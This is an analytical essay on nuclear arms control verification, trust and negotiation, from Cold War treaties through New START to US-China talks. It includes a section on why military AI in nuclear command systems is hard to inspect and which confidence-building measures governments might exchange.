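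But this trust is easy to damage. Carter claimed to have sent one of his toughest messages over the hotline, and Simon and Simon (2024) find that his exchanges with Brezhnev wore away the emotional norms that leaders had observed with each other.

### Rules for ships

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s harassing each other. They cut across each other's bows and aimed their guns, and aircraft flew low over the decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

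Under the agreement, captains must not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. A ship that shadows another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision, though the agreement doesn't specify a distance. Ships signal their manoeuvres in an agreed code, and each government gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea, such as missile firings. Naval officers meet every year to review complaints. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

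The agreement needs no inspectors, because a captain can see whether someone is aiming a gun at him. It also leaves both navies free to build and deploy whatever they like. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the two fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean. Soviet ships rehearsed attacks on American carriers, but captains mostly kept to the agreed signals and nobody fired. The rules work less well against deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the Americans were claiming a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters.

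### Inspectors at the missile factory

The INF Treaty of 1987 required much more disclosure. Each side handed over a list of its intermediate-range missiles and launchers with their locations, and updated it every six months. It also reported movements and planned eliminations through new risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Up to 30 American monitors lived beside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and Soviet monitors did the same in Utah.

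Inspectors had to tell a banned missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe the solution, a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The neutron pattern differed between the two missiles, so inspectors could identify each one without opening it.

Inspection was of little use in an emergency. American inspectors were still stationed at Votkinsk in August 1991, when hardliners detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. They could count the missiles leaving one factory, but they could not tell who controlled the thousands of warheads already deployed.

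### What ended with New START

New START, which entered into force in 2011, combined inspections with regular exchanges of data. By early 2023 the two sides had carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged about 25,000 notifications. Most of this activity had stopped well before the treaty expired.

| What the treaty provided | How often | When it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of bases | Up to 18 a year | March 2020, because of the pandemic |
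| Declarations of missiles, launchers and bombers | Twice a year | 2023 |
| Notifications of changes, including 48 hours' notice before certain missiles left the factory | As they occurred | 2023 |
| Data from missile test flights | Up to five launches a year | 2023 |
| Limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Always in force | February 2026 |

The main crisis during these years was Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Three days into it, Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert. Notifications and data exchanges nevertheless continued for another year, so American analysts could compare Russia's threats with formal reports on its missiles. But in August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation, blaming American support for Ukraine. The United States then began to withhold its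 own data. Russia said it would still observe the limits.

The treaty's expiry in February 2026 therefore ended its legal limits and the possibility of reviving its inspections. It did not affect a separate 1988 agreement under which each side notifies the other of long-range missile launches. Governments can still count silos and submarines from satellite images, but the images don't show how many warheads a missile carries. Inspectors used to check this by choosing a missile and looking at its covered front end. Each government now has to rely on estimates and what the other tells it.

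### Does checking replace trust or produce it?

During the Cold War, American officials mostly treated trust and verification as substitutes, demanding more checks the less they trusted Moscow. Alecsandru thinks some trust has to come before verification. She regards trust as a practice that two leaders create by how they deal with each other, and expects it to grow when each adapts to the other's security concerns and both are vulnerable to the same danger.

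Alecsandru's strongest example is New START. By December 2009 the negotiators still could not agree on giving each missile a serial number. Obama raised this with Medvedev in Copenhagen, comparing the numbers to barcodes, and Medvedev agreed as long as both sides did it the same way. They also compromised on inspections and test data. Moscow had offered 10 inspections a year, and Obama got 18 but accepted data from only five test flights. Alecsandru attributes these compromises to the trust the two men had built, partly in secret exchanges about missile defence.

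However, the compromises also look like ordinary bargaining. Medvedev's insistence on equal treatment required no trust. Obama gave up little, because the treaty did not limit how much weight new missiles could carry, and the Americans did not need the test data to check the limits it did set. Two months later, when Medvedev tried to add restrictions on missile defence, Obama told him there would be no treaty on those terms. There is better evidence of trust from September 2009, when American officials showed the Russians spy photographs of a secret Iranian enrichment plant, which revealed some of what American intelligence could see. But a former Pentagon official told Alecsandru that the trust between the presidents did not extend to other levels of decision-making. Her sources are also mostly American.

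Inspections might also build trust by creating a record of kept promises. In an invented example, a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is trustworthy. It assumes that an untrustworthy rival would cheat and that each inspection has a 10% chance of catching it. After 18 clean inspections, its estimate should rise to about 82%. But if inspections scare all untrustworthy governments into complying, every rival passes all 18 and the estimate should stay at 40%. The better inspections are at deterring cheating, the less a government can learn from a clean record about how its rival would behave without them.

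The INF Treaty is one test of whether inspections build trust. Its inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years in which both sides had destroyed the missiles they had promised to destroy. According to American intelligence, Russia was secretly developing a banned cruise missile by the middle of that decade, though Russia denies it. The government in Moscow had changed, so this doesn't prove that the earlier promises were insincere, but it suggests that the inspections had mostly substituted for trust rather than created it.

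To agree on arms control, rivals may not even need confidence in who will be in charge. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman argues in a recent book that uncertainty caused by political change, such as a new leader, can itself make arms control possible.

### Why rivals refuse inspectors

Rivals rarely accept inspections, even though inspections could substitute for trust. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring must be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that it helps the monitoring side attack.

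Suppose, in a simplified version of their model with invented numbers, that a secret weapons programme costs a government 2 and has a 10% chance of success in a given year. Success is worth 60, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 60 − 2, or 4. The other side cancels an arms deal worth 10 to the government if the weapon appears or if monitors detect the unfinished programme. If t is the chance that monitors detect a programme that hasn't succeeded, the expected loss from cheating is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9t), or 1 + 9t. This equals the expected gain when t is one third.

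If satellites alone detect the programme at least a third of the time, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors. If satellites detect it only 20% of the time, they need inspections. But inspectors looking for one weapon may also learn where the others are and how to destroy them. If inspections become dangerous once they raise the chance of detection above 25%, no level of inspection is both sufficient and safe, and the deal fails even though both governments would be better off with it.

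Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the early 1930s, when Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had, and again in Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq obstructed inspectors although it no longer had much to hide. The inspectors wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the men who guarded him, among other sites, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, so inspections intended to reassure it made it more suspicious.

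The superpowers had the same difficulty. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country's aircraft could photograph the other's territory. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* accepts that he wanted to reduce the fear of surprise attack. But the US air force also lacked good information on Soviet targets, and the flights would have supplied it. Moscow refused. American negotiators asked for intrusive checks in 20 of the 22 proposals that SIPRI counts, but they were less keen on being inspected themselves. Early in the INF talks they called for inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal.

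Two changes rescued the INF Treaty. The Americans limited the most intrusive monitoring to one factory and devised a sensor that recognised a banned missile without revealing details of other missiles. In Moscow, political leaders decided that the military opposed inspections mainly to hide its own waste and incompetence. The sensor made inspections less risky, while the Soviet leaders' conclusion changed only how risky they thought inspections were. Alecsandru criticises Coe and Vaynman for paying too little attention to such judgements, and she has a point, because how risky an inspection seems depends partly on what a government expects the other side to do with the results.

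### Two Soviet violations

In the summer of 1983 an American satellite photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar under construction in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one deep inside could help to guide a missile defence. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. In 1987 the government let a group of American congressmen look around the unfinished building. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Shevardnadze admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union then dismantled it.

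Critics of arms control, such as National Institute for Public Policy (2026), argue that Washington is usually slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the process. That is only partly true of Krasnoyarsk. The Reagan administration publicly accused Moscow within six months and later made the radar's removal a condition for a new treaty on strategic weapons. Still, Moscow took six years to admit the violation, even though the radar was visible from orbit.

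The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 on a large scale. The treaty banned biological weapons but provided no inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian laboratories that secretly developed weapons. Biopreparat and related military institutes came to employ tens of thousands of people.

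In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and presented the meat theory to American scientists, some of whom found it plausible. The visit spread a falsehood, even though contact between experts is supposed to improve understanding. The West learned the full extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

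The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet Biopreparat program who later emigrated, said that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying. Neither side had a way to check, so Soviet officials dismissed a true assurance, while the United States at least partly believed a false Soviet one for too long.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

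AI in nuclear command and control resembles the laboratories more than the radar. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Long-range missiles are easy to distinguish and have few uses, so inspectors can count them without learning much else. Nuclear material is hard to distinguish because the same plant can make fuel for power stations or bombs, but inspectors who visit the plant learn little about the rest of the armed forces. Governments have almost never agreed on controls for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, such as cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this category the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it.

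A satellite can photograph a data centre, but not what its computers are doing. The same program might sort radar signals, predict demand for spare parts, or recommend nuclear targets, and the building would look no different. There is also no fixed number of items to count, because an operator can copy a program in minutes. Human control is even less visible, because it depends on a procedure in a command post and on whether the officer who presses the button has really considered the decision.

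Even if inspectors got inside to examine the software and watch it run, its owners could replace it the day after they left. Inspectors also have no tool yet comparable to the INF neutron detector. Fujimoto and Benz point out that researchers cannot yet read a neural network's inner workings well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

The owners would also have good reason to refuse inspection. To judge whether warning software is safe, an inspector would want to know which sensors feed it, how strong a signal must be to cause an alarm, and what has fooled it in the past. An attacker could use the same information to evade the system or trigger a false alarm. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections thorough enough to be sufficient would probably be far from safe. Better technical tools might eventually change this, for instance by confirming that a system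 has passed an agreed test without showing how it works. No government could yet base its nuclear security on such a tool.

### What governments can exchange instead

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities, as the Incidents at Sea Agreement did. One candidate is a pledge against AI interference with nuclear command and control, which Kahl proposed in 2025. A government that noticed such interference would have some evidence of a violation, though it might struggle to tell who was responsible or whether AI was involved. Vaynman and Volpe admit that under this approach, governments can detect a violation only after the damage is done.

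Fujimoto and Benz summarise a much harsher proposal from 2025, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Instead of relying on assurances, governments would deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. But each would need to know enough about the other's projects to judge when to act, and inspection is difficult because that kind of information is hard to get. The threat would be reckless near nuclear command systems, because a government whose warning network suddenly failed might assume that an attack had begun.

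Fujimoto and Benz (2026) think the time may not be right for AI arms control. They recommend joint work by AI researchers and arms control specialists, and discuss confidence-building measures as an alternative to agreed limits. Sun's 2026 proposal to examine each step on the path to nuclear use would also begin with an exchange of information. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists measures including crisis hotlines, incident reports, joint exercises, and system cards, which describe what an AI model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. Three kinds of exchange seem practical for nuclear systems.

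Governments could explain which tasks their doctrine allows AI to perform and who must approve the results. A written account is easy to fake, but a large military has to train thousands of people in its real procedures, so a false account may eventually conflict with its manuals, its exercises or a defector's report.

Governments could also describe their testing. A government might say that it tests its warning software on simulated attacks, satellite launches and damaged data, and that an independent team must approve any update. It need not reveal the results or the alarm threshold. Shoker and colleagues note that safety research is largely separate from research into better performance, so each side can share some methods without strengthening a rival. A rival could judge from such a description whether the government has thought about the danger, but not whether it follows its own rules.

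Incident notification has the best precedent. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to a nuclear detonation. They also agreed to report unidentified objects on their warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. A modern version could cover false alarms caused by software, and the planned US-China channel for AI incidents could carry these notifications.

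A government can partly check the notifications it receives. Suppose American intelligence learns of ten malfunctions in a Chinese warning network, and China reports eight of them without knowing which ones the Americans have found. The United States can then estimate that China reports about 80% of the malfunctions that American intelligence can detect. It learns much less about faults that leave no trace outside the command post. A government may also choose to report only its harmless failures.

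A true notification can also fail to reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched on 25 January 1995, but the message never reached the radar crews. They saw what might have been an American missile, and the alarm went up to Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated. Any agreement on AI incidents would have to specify who passes a notification to the people watching the screens, and perhaps how to enter it into the software that advises them.

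### How much weight an assurance can bear

If nobody can verify a government's assurance that humans control its nuclear weapons, the assurance alone gives other states little reason to believe it. A better reason is that leaders are themselves reluctant to let a machine start a nuclear war. That reluctance is weakest in governments that fear losing their leaders in a first strike, so their assurances are the least reliable, even though they matter most.

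Assurances can still support decisions where a mistake would do little harm. An American analyst who has read an account of Chinese procedures may interpret a strange alert more sensibly, and if the account was false, he has lost only a little time. Giving up a protection because of an assurance is riskier. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme for about twenty years after signing a promise not to, and the United States could tolerate its mistake in trusting that promise partly because it had kept its nuclear deterrent. A government that accepts a rival's word on AI should similarly keep forces that could survive a first strike, and enough time for its leaders to question an alarm.

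## Do talks improve relations, or do better relations make talks succeed?

The Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme during some of the friendliest years of the Cold War, while its leaders held summits with American presidents and signed agreements. Sceptics of arms control think such cases are typical. They argue that talks do not make hostile governments less hostile and succeed only once relations have improved for other reasons. If they are right, a network of officials who trust each other is more likely to result from good relations than to cause them.

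### The sceptics' argument

The argument starts from the claim that governments arm because they are in conflict, not the other way round. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) quotes the American diplomat George Kennan, who called armaments "a symptom rather than a cause". The claim is clearly true of Germany in the 1930s, where Hitler rearmed to pursue aims he had already published. It is less true of two governments that mainly fear each other, because each side's weapons may be a large part of why the other is hostile.

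The sceptics then argue that a government with hostile aims will not bargain away the weapons it needs to achieve them. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) thinks Americans overlook this because they assume their opponents share their goals. Once a conflict over aims ends, the weapons matter less and agreements come easily, as they did in the early 1990s. In his 1992 book *House of Cards*, Gray called this the arms control paradox: the more strongly governments are motivated to fight each other, the less interest they have in limits, so arms control is possible only when there is little need for it.

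But hostile states may still want to avoid war. The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile for forty years, and neither wanted a nuclear war. Larsen (2002) explains in *An Introduction to Arms Control* that the founders of arms control theory, among them Thomas Schelling, Morton Halperin and Hedley Bull, relied on this shared interest. Earlier writers had assumed that political tension must ease before arms control could begin. The founders thought the danger of nuclear war gave enemies enough reason to begin at once, and that governments could work on their weapons and their quarrels at the same time. Dodge also quotes Bull, who wrote that technical solutions achieve nothing unless the political conditions for arms control are present. Bull's two positions are compatible if a shared fear of war can be one of those conditions.

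Gray's conclusion that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant" is also hard to test, because a critic can dismiss any agreement between enemies as unimportant and any agreement between friends as unnecessary. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972 while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. Dodge thinks the treaty was harmful because it gave up an American advantage in missile defence. If she is right, the treaty was important, and an agreement on better terms could presumably do some good.

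At Trachtenberg's symposium in September 2025, Dodge called it a fallacy to believe that negotiations improve political relations and that the process therefore matters as much as the substance. A government that holds this belief may accept poor terms to keep the talks going, expecting goodwill in return, and that risk exists even if Gray is wrong.

### The problem of cause and effect

Talks and good relations often occur together, but this does not show which caused the other. A third development, such as a new leader or a common enemy, may have produced both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that talks have no effect, and that over 100 years of rivalry, relations improve in 50 years and worsen in 50. The governments hold talks in 40 of the improving years but only 10 of the worsening ones, because talking to the enemy is more popular when things are going well. Talks would then look very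 effective, because relations improved in 80% of the years with talks and only 20% of the years without.

It is just as easy to underestimate the effect of talks. Even if talks always helped, they could seem ineffective if governments turned to them mainly after a crisis, when relations are least likely to recover.

| Period | Relations improve with talks | Relations improve without talks |
|---|---|---|
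| After a crisis | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Calm | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| All periods | 56 of 100 (56%) | 62 of 100 (62%) |

Talks improve the odds of better relations both after a crisis and in calm periods, but when the two are combined, talks appear to make relations slightly worse. An advocate who lists friendly summits may be crediting talks with goodwill that already existed, and a sceptic who lists treaties that were followed by hostility may be blaming the talks for tensions that had other causes.

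Talks that begin in a hostile period are better evidence of whether talks improve relations, because good relations cannot have caused them. Talks that continue while relations worsen are also useful, since they test whether a working channel is enough to stop the decline. Talks interrupted for a reason unrelated to the state of relations would be better still. The pandemic halted New START inspections in March 2020, but it is hard to learn much from that interruption because relations were already so poor and so many other exchanges continued.

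SALT originated while US-Soviet relations were hostile. Perkovich's *No Losers* traces it to a secret letter that President Johnson sent Premier Kosygin in January 1967, during the Vietnam War. Johnson wrote that he was under pressure to build missile defences and more missiles, that Moscow would then feel compelled to respond, and that both countries would pay "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. He could make this argument without liking or trusting Kosygin, so the talks that followed are evidence against the view that relations must improve first.

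### Détente, from 1972 to 1979

U.S.-Soviet relations improved after the SALT talks opened in 1969, and the early 1970s became known as détente, a French word for the easing of tension. But Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, Nixon was making overtures to Beijing, and Moscow wanted Western grain and technology. Any of these could have made Soviet leaders friendlier without SALT, so the end of détente is better evidence than its beginning of whether talks improve relations.

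At the Moscow summit of May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the two arms agreements and a declaration of principles, which stated that attempts to gain a one-sided advantage were inconsistent with good relations. The second round of SALT began that November and lasted until Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. During those years the United States put its nuclear forces on alert over the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and the Soviet Union supported Cuban troops in Angola and Ethiopia. In December 1979, Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan. Nearly seven years of regular negotiation, with many of the same people taking part, had not stopped relations from getting worse. This is strong evidence that such a process is not enough to produce lasting trust between governments.

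Dodge goes further and argues that arms control helped cause the decline by letting Moscow gain a nuclear advantage that made it bolder. She cites Georgy Shakhnazarov, a Soviet party official, who later said Soviet military power had peaked in the late 1970s and "was seeking to find a use for itself". His remark is about military power in general, not SALT. Dodge also says Soviet strategic warheads increased about fourfold between 1972 and 1985, and that SALT did nothing to limit this growth. But failing to prevent a build-up is different from causing it, and the United States was also adding thousands of warheads in these years by putting several on each missile.

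Détente's record on understanding is mixed. The delegations learned a good deal about missiles, but détente ended for other reasons. In a public speech to his party congress in 1976, Brezhnev said that détente did not abolish the class struggle, so Americans could have known that he meant to keep supporting revolutions abroad. Yet days after the invasion of Afghanistan, Carter said it had changed his opinion of Soviet aims more than anything else since he took office. The talks had not prepared him for the invasion, perhaps because they were about missiles.

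Carter then asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, and the Senate never voted on it. Both governments still kept roughly to the treaty's limits until 1986, and in 1985 Reagan had a working missile submarine dismantled to stay within them. If arms control simply followed political relations, this restraint should have ended in 1980. The dismantling also counts against a possible reply from Dodge, that the limits were too loose to matter.

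### New START and the reset

In August 2008 Russia invaded Georgia, and relations with Washington fell to their lowest point since the collapse of the Soviet Union. President Obama took office the following January and announced a "reset". American and Russian negotiators began work on New START that spring, and Obama and Medvedev signed the treaty in April 2010. Three months later Steven Pifer, a former ambassador to Ukraine, told a Senate committee that relations had improved substantially and that the treaty had been "a major driver of that improvement".

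In *New START and U.S. National Security*, Pifer gives two main pieces of evidence. Russia was letting American military aircraft fly troops and weapons over its territory to Afghanistan, and it had become tougher on Iran, delaying the delivery of air defence missiles and voting for new UN sanctions. He also says the treaty could have helped. The Bush administration had wanted to limit only warheads, but Obama agreed to limit missiles and bombers too, which showed Moscow that he was willing to take its concerns into account.

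The explanation is plausible, but the timing only partly supports it. Russia agreed to the flights in July 2009, nine months before the treaty was signed, though negotiations were already under way. Its tougher line on Iran had other possible causes. In September 2009 American officials showed the Russians evidence of a secret Iranian enrichment plant, and Obama cancelled the planned missile defence sites in Poland and the Czech Republic that Moscow had opposed. Pifer himself says only that the change on Iran "coincided with" progress on the treaty.

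Dodge's reply also has problems. When she quoted Pifer at the symposium, she added a bracketed note that dated the improvement from the start of the negotiations, but he had dated it from the low point in 2008. His actual claim is in one way easier to attack than her version, because relations often recover somewhat after a war and because a new president had announced a change of policy before the negotiators met. Dodge instead cites Putin's 2007 speech declaring his hostility and Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine. Neither shows that relations did not improve, since the speech came before the improvement and the invasion shows only that it did not last.

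The improvement did not last long. By the end of 2012, Washington and Moscow had quarrelled over NATO's intervention in Libya, and Putin had returned to the presidency after protests that he blamed on the United States. Each country's inspectors kept visiting the other's bases, even after Russia annexed Crimea. As with SALT II, the channel kept working while relations got worse. If New START did improve relations, the effect was too weak to survive Medvedev's departure.

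Pifer put better relations last among his five reasons for approving the treaty. His second reason was that inspections and data exchanges would give American planners information, so they would not have to assume the worst. The inspections ended in 2020, but the data exchanges continued until a year into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, long after the reset had failed.

### How talks can do harm

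Dodge believes that hopes for New START gave Americans false confidence, and that Washington wasted years in which it could have rebuilt its capacity to produce nuclear weapons and pressed its allies to spend more on defence. The US Army shipped its last tanks home from Europe in April 2013, less than a year before Russia seized Crimea. But hopes for the treaty may not have caused the troop cuts. People who expected a lasting peace with Russia would have welcomed both treaties and troop cuts, and Dodge herself blames the cuts partly on a belief that trade would make Russia and China more moderate.

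Talks can also lead to more military spending. Perkovich points out that presidents often have to promise money for new weapons to win support for a treaty. Senator Stuart Symington complained in 1972 that the Nixon administration was using SALT to "sandbag the Congress" into buying more arms. The Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex while seeking votes for New START.

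There is better evidence that governments with a treaty to protect become reluctant to admit bad news. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state in the first Trump administration, told Trachtenberg's symposium that in 2008 Russia began testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, but that the Obama administration did not publicly call this a violation until 2014. He said Britain, France and Germany were also slow to accept the American finding because they feared doing so would end the treaty. Ford belonged to the administration that withdrew from the treaty, so he has an interest in this account. If he is right, the governments' wish to preserve the treaty damaged understanding, because they avoided a conclusion that their own intelligence supported.

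Another danger is that one side negotiates to gain an advantage. Maurer (2021), in *Arms Control Among Rivals*, recommends that the United States do this openly. Under this approach, it would refuse limits where it has a decisive lead, as in missile defence, and seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate, as in long-range nuclear forces. Where it does not want to compete, as in shorter-range nuclear weapons, it would let its rivals keep their lead, preferably in return for concessions elsewhere. A government that follows this advice and believes it leads in military AI will readily discuss principles but refuse limits.

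Maurer (2022), in *Competitive Arms Control*, argues that American leaders used SALT in much this way, to channel the nuclear competition towards areas where the United States had an advantage. His earlier article, *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes how Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, approached the ABM Treaty. They first wanted missile defences at 12 sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on paying for even the first phase, and the vice-president broke the tie. Laird and Packard then supported strict limits, to hold the Soviet Union to as few sites as Congress would fund in the United States. When Congress seemed willing to fund more, they asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. They later proposed thousands of interceptors for the United States while the Soviet Union kept its single site around Moscow. Nixon thought this was impossible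 to negotiate, and the treaty allowed two sites each.

This history weakens the sceptics' claim that the Americans were naive. J.D. Crouch, a former deputy national security adviser, said at the symposium that Americans treated SALT as a seminar for educating the Soviets, who were engaged in power politics. But Laird and Packard were clearly engaged in power politics too. Their demand for four sites to one, like the Soviet proposal to deal with defences first, showed which programme they valued most.

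A government can also negotiate to gain time. Dodge cites a study of the Anglo-German naval talks of 1909 to 1911, which found that Germany prolonged them largely to avoid provoking a British attack before the German fleet was strong enough. The tactic gained Germany little because Britain refused to reduce its lead to the minimum that Germany proposed. The same tactic would be more dangerous to a government that paused its own buildup during the talks.

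A government can punish a rival by closing a channel the rival has come to value. Russia suspended New START in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and China has also suspended talks to show its displeasure. President Johnson called off a summit on missile talks in August 1968 after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Suspending talks cuts off information when both sides are most likely to misjudge each other, and the more secretive government probably loses less. If talks stop, Chinese officials can still read the Pentagon's budget and watch congressional hearings, but Americans have no comparable view of Chinese planning.

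### The defenders' reply

Perkovich accepts that arms control is difficult between enemies, but argues that seeking restraint can help improve relations, which then make further restraint easier. Reagan and Gorbachev's dealings fit this description. Gorbachev's new policies made the INF Treaty possible, and his concessions in it helped change Reagan's mind about him. But someone has to make the first concession, and Perkovich believes that compromise now hurts American politicians at home. He therefore suggests starting with offers that test a rival's intentions, which even a refusal would help reveal. For example, Washington could propose talks with China on trading limits on missile interceptors for limits on missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres.

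This reply defends the possibility of trust, but the history of détente and the reset suggests that trust between governments seldom comes from talks alone. The case for understanding is stronger, because a government can learn about an enemy even if the hostility continues. Defenders can even reverse Gray's paradox and argue that governments most need information about their enemies. Washington has little need to count the warheads on British submarines, since it does not expect Britain to use them against the United States, but a wrong guess about Russian or Chinese forces could start a war or waste a fortune.

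Hostility makes information more valuable but also less reliable, unless the side receiving it can check it. Talks on AI offer few ways to check, so the sceptics' warnings about false confidence and one-sided bargaining apply even to talks meant only to inform.

Defenders also object that sceptics judge talks against what supporters promised, when they should judge them against rivalry without talks. This is fair, but the result of that comparison depends on what the governments would have done otherwise. If they would have built the same weapons without talks, SALT was probably worthwhile. Dodge's alternative is an American build-up that included missile defences, and judging it requires knowing how Moscow would have responded. Johnson assumed in his letter that Moscow would build more missiles, whereas Dodge thinks that Soviet plans depended little on what the Americans did. The disagreement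 about talks is therefore partly about what drives an arms race.

Exchanging information has not reconciled India and Pakistan, but each knows which nuclear sites the other has declared. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities and to exchange lists of them, which they have done every January since 1992. They fought a war in 1999 and exchanged lists again the following January.

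## US-China military and nuclear talks before AI

India and Pakistan began exchanging lists of nuclear sites without first settling their dispute. The United States and China have no comparable exchange about their nuclear forces, and McKeon and Melamed's *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks* finds "almost no tradition" of negotiation between them on strategic issues. One reason is that they disagree about whether disclosure or trust should come first. American officials tend to want China to reveal more about its forces, and expect trust to grow from that. Chinese officials and scholars tend to want evidence of good American intentions first, and think disclosure is safe only after a government has that evidence.

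### Trust as a starting point or a result

In May 2024 Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a Senate committee that Washington would "increase diplomatic pressure" on China to be more open about its nuclear forces (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*). This approach draws on Cold War thinking that a government that discloses its forces leaves its rival less to guess at, and that each small agreement it keeps makes the next one easier.

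Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh (2024), in *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures*, gathered Chinese views from publications and interviews. A scholar of language told them that in Chinese thinking, confidence-building measures result from trust, because nobody can have faith in an agreement signed by a party they distrust. He compared Western banks, which look at a borrower's assets and rely on the law to make him pay, with private lenders in Ming dynasty China, who worked at the edge of the law and looked at a borrower's reputation. These lenders relied on reputation because the law could not force a powerful debtor to repay, not because they were more moral than other people. Nuclear powers are in a similar position, since no court can enforce an agreement between them.

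A second scholar blamed translation, because the Chinese version of "confidence-building measures" that the United Nations adopted uses *xinren*, which means faith in someone. Faith in a nuclear rival would mean believing that it will not use its weapons, but deterrence requires each side to believe that the other might. Confidence in the English sense requires only knowing the other side's forces and declared policy. Some of the quarrel over sequence might therefore disappear if Americans called what they want predictability instead of trust.

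But culture is probably not the main explanation, because China has accepted practical measures from a neighbour it did not trust. It fought a war with India over their border in 1962 and has never settled the dispute. But the two governments agreed in 1993 to reduce their forces along the line of control, and in 1996 to keep combat aircraft at least 10 kilometres from it. When their troops clashed in 2020, they fought with sticks and stones. At least 24 men died, but the fighting did not spread. In 1996 China also agreed with Russia and three Central Asian states to exchange information about forces within 100 kilometres of their borders. Witherspoon and colleagues concede that China may prefer such deals because it has more leverage over its neighbours than over the United States.

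Chinese experts also disagree among themselves. The nuclear scholar Wu Riqiang surveyed their writings and found that some thought regular military exchanges were the only way to increase trust, while others thought transparency was overrated and mutual restraint was more important.

### Why a smaller arsenal stays hidden

The Chinese authors Liu Huaqiu and Zheng Hua explained the case for secrecy in 1997. They wrote that openness helps a strong military power by displaying its strength, but "for militarily weak countries it exposes their vulnerabilities".

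An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an attacker can destroy 95% of the launchers it can find. A country with 400 launchers could publish the position of every one and still have 20 left after the attack. A country with 40 would have only 2 left, and missile defences might stop those. If the smaller country hid half its launchers, it would have 21 left, about as many as the larger country has without hiding any. Hiding the total also helps, because an attacker that has destroyed 40 launchers cannot rule out that there were 45.

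Chinese experts take this danger seriously. Wu calculated that in 2010, with its weapons on low alert, China had only a 38% chance of successfully retaliating against the United States. Chinese strategists describe accurate American conventional missiles as a sword that could destroy most of China's nuclear weapons without the United States using its own, and missile defences as a shield that could stop the few China managed to fire.

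This is a better reason to hide where the missiles are than to hide how many there are. An opponent that does not know the total may assume a high one and build more weapons in response, which leaves the smaller arsenal no safer. In 2021 American researchers studying commercial satellite images found more than 100 missile silos under construction in China's western desert. Beijing had not announced this major expansion or explained its purpose, so Americans first learned of it from the images.

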